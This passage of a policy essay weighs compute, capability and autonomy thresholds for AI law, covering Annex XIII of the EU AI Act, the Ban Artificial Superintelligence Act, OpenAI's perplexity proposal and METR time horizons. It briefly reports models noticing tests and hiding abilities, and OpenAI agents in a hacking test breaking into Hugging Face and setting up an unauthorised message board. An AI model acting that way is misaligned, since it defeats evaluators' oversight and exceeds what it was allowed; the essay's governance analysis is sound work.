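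Finally, lawmakers must decide how to treat models whose test results are inconclusive. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article for the campaign group ControlAI, reports that OpenAI announced in August that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities in one of its models. A law that applies only when a test proves a capability would not cover that model, but a law that applies unless the developer can rule the capability out would. The second rule is safer, but it could cover many harmless models if the tests are poor.

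Bilge also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models reached such levels. This matters for existing law because California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both expect developers to use capability thresholds, but mostly let each developer set its own. A developer that also runs the tests and employs the people who judge the results can change those as well as the threshold.

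### The criteria in Annex XIII

The AI Act allows the Commission to designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 operations. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it must take into account:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
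- the training compute, or substitutes such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, with high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users
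- the number of registered end-users.

Only the fifth item in the annex is mainly about what the model can do. The annex does not name a particular test, set a minimum level of capability or specify how much weight each item has, so the decision is left to the Commission's discretion. A developer therefore cannot tell from the annex in advance whether its model will qualify.

The Commission's discretion is useful for capable models that fall below compute thresholds. The 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier distillation example had a count of only about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, but the Commission could still designate it if evaluators found it as good at hacking as the largest models. The Commission could not designate a learning thermostat, however many people bought one, because the annex applies only to general-purpose models.

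The Act's comparison with the most advanced models applies here too, so a model could become less likely to qualify as others improve. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

### The case for measuring capability

Supporters of capability thresholds argue that the law should measure the danger it is meant to reduce. If a model can plan a serious cyberattack, the danger to a hospital is the same whether the ability came from a huge training run, from distillation or from letting the model make 100 attempts. A test can detect the ability in all three cases, so long as it gives the model the tools and time that an attacker would have.

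Capability tests can also exempt harmless models from duties. A very large weather-forecasting model could exceed a compute threshold even though it could not write malicious code.

Defining advanced AI by capability also suits a law that has to last. As training methods improve, the same number of training operations produces a more capable model each year, while "can break into a well-defended network" keeps much the same meaning. But network defenses also improve, so somebody would have to update the test.

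### Saturation, test awareness and late results

Tests saturate, meaning models score so close to full marks that the results no longer distinguish between them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating.

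A legal threshold of 85% on MMLU would have seemed demanding in 2020, but GPT-4 passed it three years later and every frontier model passes it now. This is a problem if the exam was only a substitute for something harder to test, such as the ability to design a weapon. If a score of 85% marked a real danger, the legal duties should apply to all those models.

An index that combines many tests can measure progress for longer than a single test can, because the harder tests still distinguish between models after the easier ones saturate. Epoch AI maintains one and uses it to distinguish gains due to extra compute from gains due to better software. The index is a good way to identify the most advanced models, as the AI Act's comparative definition requires. It is much less useful for a law about pathogens, because a model could rise on the index by getting better at mathematics. Equal gains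 in score may also differ greatly in importance. Even going from 0% to 5% on a set of unsolved scientific problems probably matters more than going from 70% to 90% on an exam.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist expects more of this as models improve (Pachocki, 2026). This is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model lies to its user, than for tests of ability. A model that breaks into the imitation network has the ability to do so, whether or not it noticed the test. But a model that fails may be hiding its ability. Low scores are therefore weaker evidence than high ones, which is another reason to ask developers to rule an ability out.

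The hardest problem is timing, because a developer can test a finished model only once it exists, and by then staff may be using it and thieves may want to steal it. Testing partly trained versions helps, but an ability can appear late in training or only when someone connects the model to new tools. Testing is also risky. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test of their hacking skills, so a law that required secure containment only after a model had failed such a test would have applied too late to prevent the incident.

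### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Its definition relies heavily on capabilities and is broad because it has no test or pass mark. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress, though some employees of leading AI companies support it.

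*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, gives two definitions of superintelligence. One covers systems whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The other covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. "Match" is a low standard for superintelligence. Current language models arguably match an ordinary person at many tasks, including translation, arithmetic and programming, and the summary does not specify which humans to compare them with.

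The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to provide "uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The bill's list also includes getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

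According to Reason, the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of these traits, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as intentional violations. The article argues that the bill would therefore outlaw what frontier companies make today. Its best evidence is a press release in which the sponsors said that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI".

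This criticism is largely right about the wording. The trait does not specify how much of the research a system must "automate", and a program that chooses the settings for a training run already automates a small part of it. "Greatly accelerate" is more open to argument, since a tool that cuts a year's research to ten months might not qualify.

Neither sponsor seems to have answered the article directly. In September, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. He addressed the fear that the bill would stop AI altogether, but not the complaint about frontier models. The sponsors might reasonably say that the bill is meant to stop today's most dangerous work. By that standard the definition is not over-inclusive, although "precursor" is an odd word for an ability that they say models already have.

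The definition could still cover more than frontier models. A poker program deceives humans by bluffing, and a self-tuning PID controller literally modifies its own functions when it changes its gains. A court would probably decide that neither ability "could lead to" superintelligence, but courts would have to make that judgement for thousands of harmless products. Critics make the same complaint about the word "infers" in the OECD definition.

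Lawmakers could define research automation more precisely by borrowing a measure from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes tracking how much of a company's AI research is done by AI. A law could then apply above a stated share, as measured by outside evaluators. The share would be hard to agree on, though, because counting lines of code, hours saved or ideas would give very different results.

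Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. This narrower scope would exclude the poker program and the controller but leave open what counts as self-improvement, a term the larger bill mentions once and never defines.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers can calculate it without agreeing on a list of dangerous traits.

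A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose that, for three tokens in a row, the model had given the token that actually came next a probability of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is each of these probabilities:

(0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so here it is e^1.39, or about 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

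OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains. The loss was about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7) for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1) when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2. Small differences in loss evidently matter a great deal, so a limit would need very careful measurement.

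Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

One advantage of the proposal over compute is that if a better training method produces the same model with half the operations, the perplexity stays the same while the compute figure halves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for tracking progress and quotes a METR employee who for this reason considers it much better than compute alone.

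### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

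Loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief cites Kaplan's figures, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, a reasoning model, both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Anthropic used. A law based on loss would treat the two models alike.

Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss would encourage companies to compensate with more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A developer might also game the limit by choosing test code that is unusually hard to predict.

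The companies' figures are not comparable yet either, since each uses its own private code. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic also splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/4. A model that treats the word as a single token has a perplexity of 4, while one that splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, even though both predicted the word equally well.

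Comparability is the easiest of these problems to fix. An outside body could keep a secret collection of text and measure every model's loss per character instead of per token. The second model would then gain nothing from its shorter tokens. That body could also prevent developers from choosing convenient test material.

The omission of reinforcement learning is more serious because no change to the text would correct it. It matters most for a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki did not propose one and mentioned other measurements too. Perplexity might work as an early warning that a model's first stage of training has produced something unusually strong, but a regulator could not use it to determine whether the finished model can break into a hospital's computer systems.

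### Two meanings of autonomy

The OECD and EU use "autonomy" to mean acting without human involvement. In this sense, a thermostat is highly autonomous, more so than a software agent that asks permission before every command, even if the agent can write and run programs on a company's servers.

A measure of frontier risk needs to account for what a system can do without human involvement, including the range of actions it can take. A thermostat can only switch a heater on or off, whereas an agent with a command line and an internet connection can do almost anything a programmer can do at a computer.

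Task length also matters, because a long task gives a system more chances to go wrong before anyone notices. The ability to set sub-goals matters too. If someone asks an agent to make a website faster, the agent might decide to read the server's logs, write a test and then rewrite part of the database, even though the user mentioned none of those steps. The agents' message board in the Hugging Face incident was such a step, and OpenAI had not authorised it.

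Some drafters have begun to include autonomy in their definitions of advanced AI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, includes long-term autonomous operation in its definition of superintelligence, according to the bill tracker CongressDocket. "Long-term" would exclude an agent that stops after ten minutes. It would not exclude a thermostat, but the definition also requires superhuman cognitive performance, which a thermostat lacks.

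### A scale of agent autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy according to the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | operator | the user directs the work and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | collaborator | the user and the agent share the planning and the work |
| 3 | consultant | the agent leads but asks for the user's advice and preferences |
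| 4 | approver | the agent asks only when it is stuck or needs permission for a risky step |
| 5 | observer | the agent works alone, and the user can watch or stop it |

The levels depend on how a company designs its product, so the company can use the scale to describe the product without measuring its intelligence. The same model could power a Level 1 assistant and a Level 5 agent. The scale is therefore helpful to a regulator once a company has chosen its settings, but it does not show how dangerous the underlying model could become with different settings.

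The scale is also closer to the EU's sense of autonomy than it first appears. It was designed for AI agents, but a thermostat would be at Level 5, because its owner can only watch it, change the target temperature or switch it off. A legal threshold at Level 4 or 5 would therefore need another condition to exclude ordinary control software.

### METR's time horizon

A legal definition of advanced AI could include a condition based on task length. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon" on software tasks. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Epoch AI uses it as one of four measures of AI progress.

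METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at nearly five hours. In February 2026 it estimated the next version, Opus 4.6, at about 14.5 hours, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 98 hours. The range was so wide because the model could already do most of the tasks in the set, which left few hard ones to measure it with. A law with an eight-hour threshold would probably have covered Opus 4.6, but METR could not have been sure.

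Those figures are too low for the best models now. According to Reason, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A legal threshold measured in hours could therefore become outdated as quickly as one measured in operations.

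The five-hour figure is how long the task would take a person, not how long the model works alone. Anthropic found that 99.9% of uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code, its programming tool, were shorter than about 42 minutes. Models work faster than people, and users often interrupt them.

The choice of a 50% success rate also matters. If a model's chance of failing were the same for every minute of a task, a five-hour horizon at 50% would shrink to a little over four minutes at 99%. A hospital that wanted to rely on an agent would care more about the 99% horizon, but a criminal who can try again after every failure might be satisfied with 50% reliability. That makes 50% a defensible choice for a law about misuse.

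### Scoring a thermostat, a car and an agent

The table scores three systems on both meanings of autonomy, using judgement rather than measurement. The car has no safety driver, and the software agent works at Level 4.

| System | Acts without a human | Range of actions | Length of tasks | Sets sub-goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | high | very low: switches a heater | one decision at a time | no |
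| Self-driving car | high | moderate, but only driving | one journey | some, such as changing lanes before an exit |
| Software agent | medium | high: whatever its tools allow | hours or days of skilled human work | yes |

The thermostat and the car rank highest for autonomy in the OECD and EU sense, and the agent ranks lowest. The other three columns reverse that order. A law whose only test was "a high level of autonomy" could therefore regulate the thermostat more strictly than the agent.

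A system that scores low in those columns can still be dangerous. A self-driving car, for example, can kill someone with one wrong decision about when to brake. But road-safety regulators can set rules for driving because they know what the car will be used for, whereas nobody can list every use of a general software agent.

A company could also avoid an autonomy threshold by adding a human approval step that provides little oversight. An agent that needs an employee to click "approve" 500 times a day is nominally at Level 4, but the employee has probably stopped reading the requests. A law on agents could borrow California's test for human involvement in automated decisions, though few people can review code as fast as an agent writes it.

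### Compute, capability and autonomy compared

| Basis | What it excludes | What it misses | When developers can measure it | How they can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | all simple control software and most small models | distilled models and gains from computation at run time | before training, by estimate | leave out some of the computation, or build on another company's model |
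| Capability | any model that cannot do the named dangerous thing, whatever its size | abilities that nobody thought to test, or that a model hides | during and after training | choose an easy test, or train the model to do badly |
| Autonomy, in the fuller sense | thermostats, and chatbots that only answer questions | a dangerous model that gives a criminal advice one answer at a time | after someone adds tools and permissions | add nominal approvals, or split a long task into short ones |

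Autonomy looks weakest as the only trigger for duties on a model's developer, because another company can change the model's autonomy by connecting new tools. It is better suited to duties on the company that deploys an agent, such as keeping logs and making sure someone can stop the agent. Annex XIII is a sensible compromise because it includes autonomy and tools among the factors for evaluating a model.

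### Compute first, capability tests second

Training compute can be measured early but is a poor guide to danger, while capability tests are more informative but come later. Several proposals therefore use both. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains that developers of these systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and disclose internal material such as code and training data. The programme would assess the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control. The energy secretary could propose a replacement for the compute threshold, subject to approval by Congress.

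How a law combines the two conditions makes a large difference. Suppose developers release 200 general-purpose models in a year. Thirty exceed the compute threshold, and six of those have a dangerous ability. Another four have a dangerous ability but are below the threshold. Suppose also that a thorough test costs €500,000 and always gives the right answer.

| Design | Models tested | Cost | Dangerous models found |
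|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only above the compute threshold | 30 | €15 million | 6 of 10 |
| Tests for every general-purpose model | 200 | €100 million | 10 of 10 |
| Tests above the threshold, plus 10 smaller models that look suspicious | 40 | €20 million | 6 to 10 of 10 |

The third design depends on good evidence about which smaller models to test. Reports from outside researchers would help, as would requiring developers to disclose when they have distilled a larger model. The AI Act comes closest to this design, because the provider of a model above its compute threshold can use test results to argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can use Annex XIII to add models below the threshold.

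The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines compute and capability in another way: either one is enough to bring a system under the bill. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had set rules, after which companies would need a charter. A separate ban would cover any system with a single precursor trait, whatever its size, so the compute figure does not narrow the vague list of traits. If the ban on traits applied only to systems above 10^25 operations, it would clearly exclude the poker program and the PID controller, but it might also exclude a distilled model that had learned to design weapons.

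A compute threshold works best as a filter if crossing it triggers some duties before test results are available. A developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations could have to notify the regulator and secure its test environment before starting. Evaluators could test partly trained versions at agreed points and the finished model before staff began using it. Any extra safeguards would depend on what they found. If the company later gave the model new tools or let it work without approval, it would have to test the resulting agent again.

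Such a law would have required OpenAI to place its prototype in secure containment before the first hacking test, even if the company never meant to sell it. This would have applied only if the prototype's training had exceeded the law's compute threshold.
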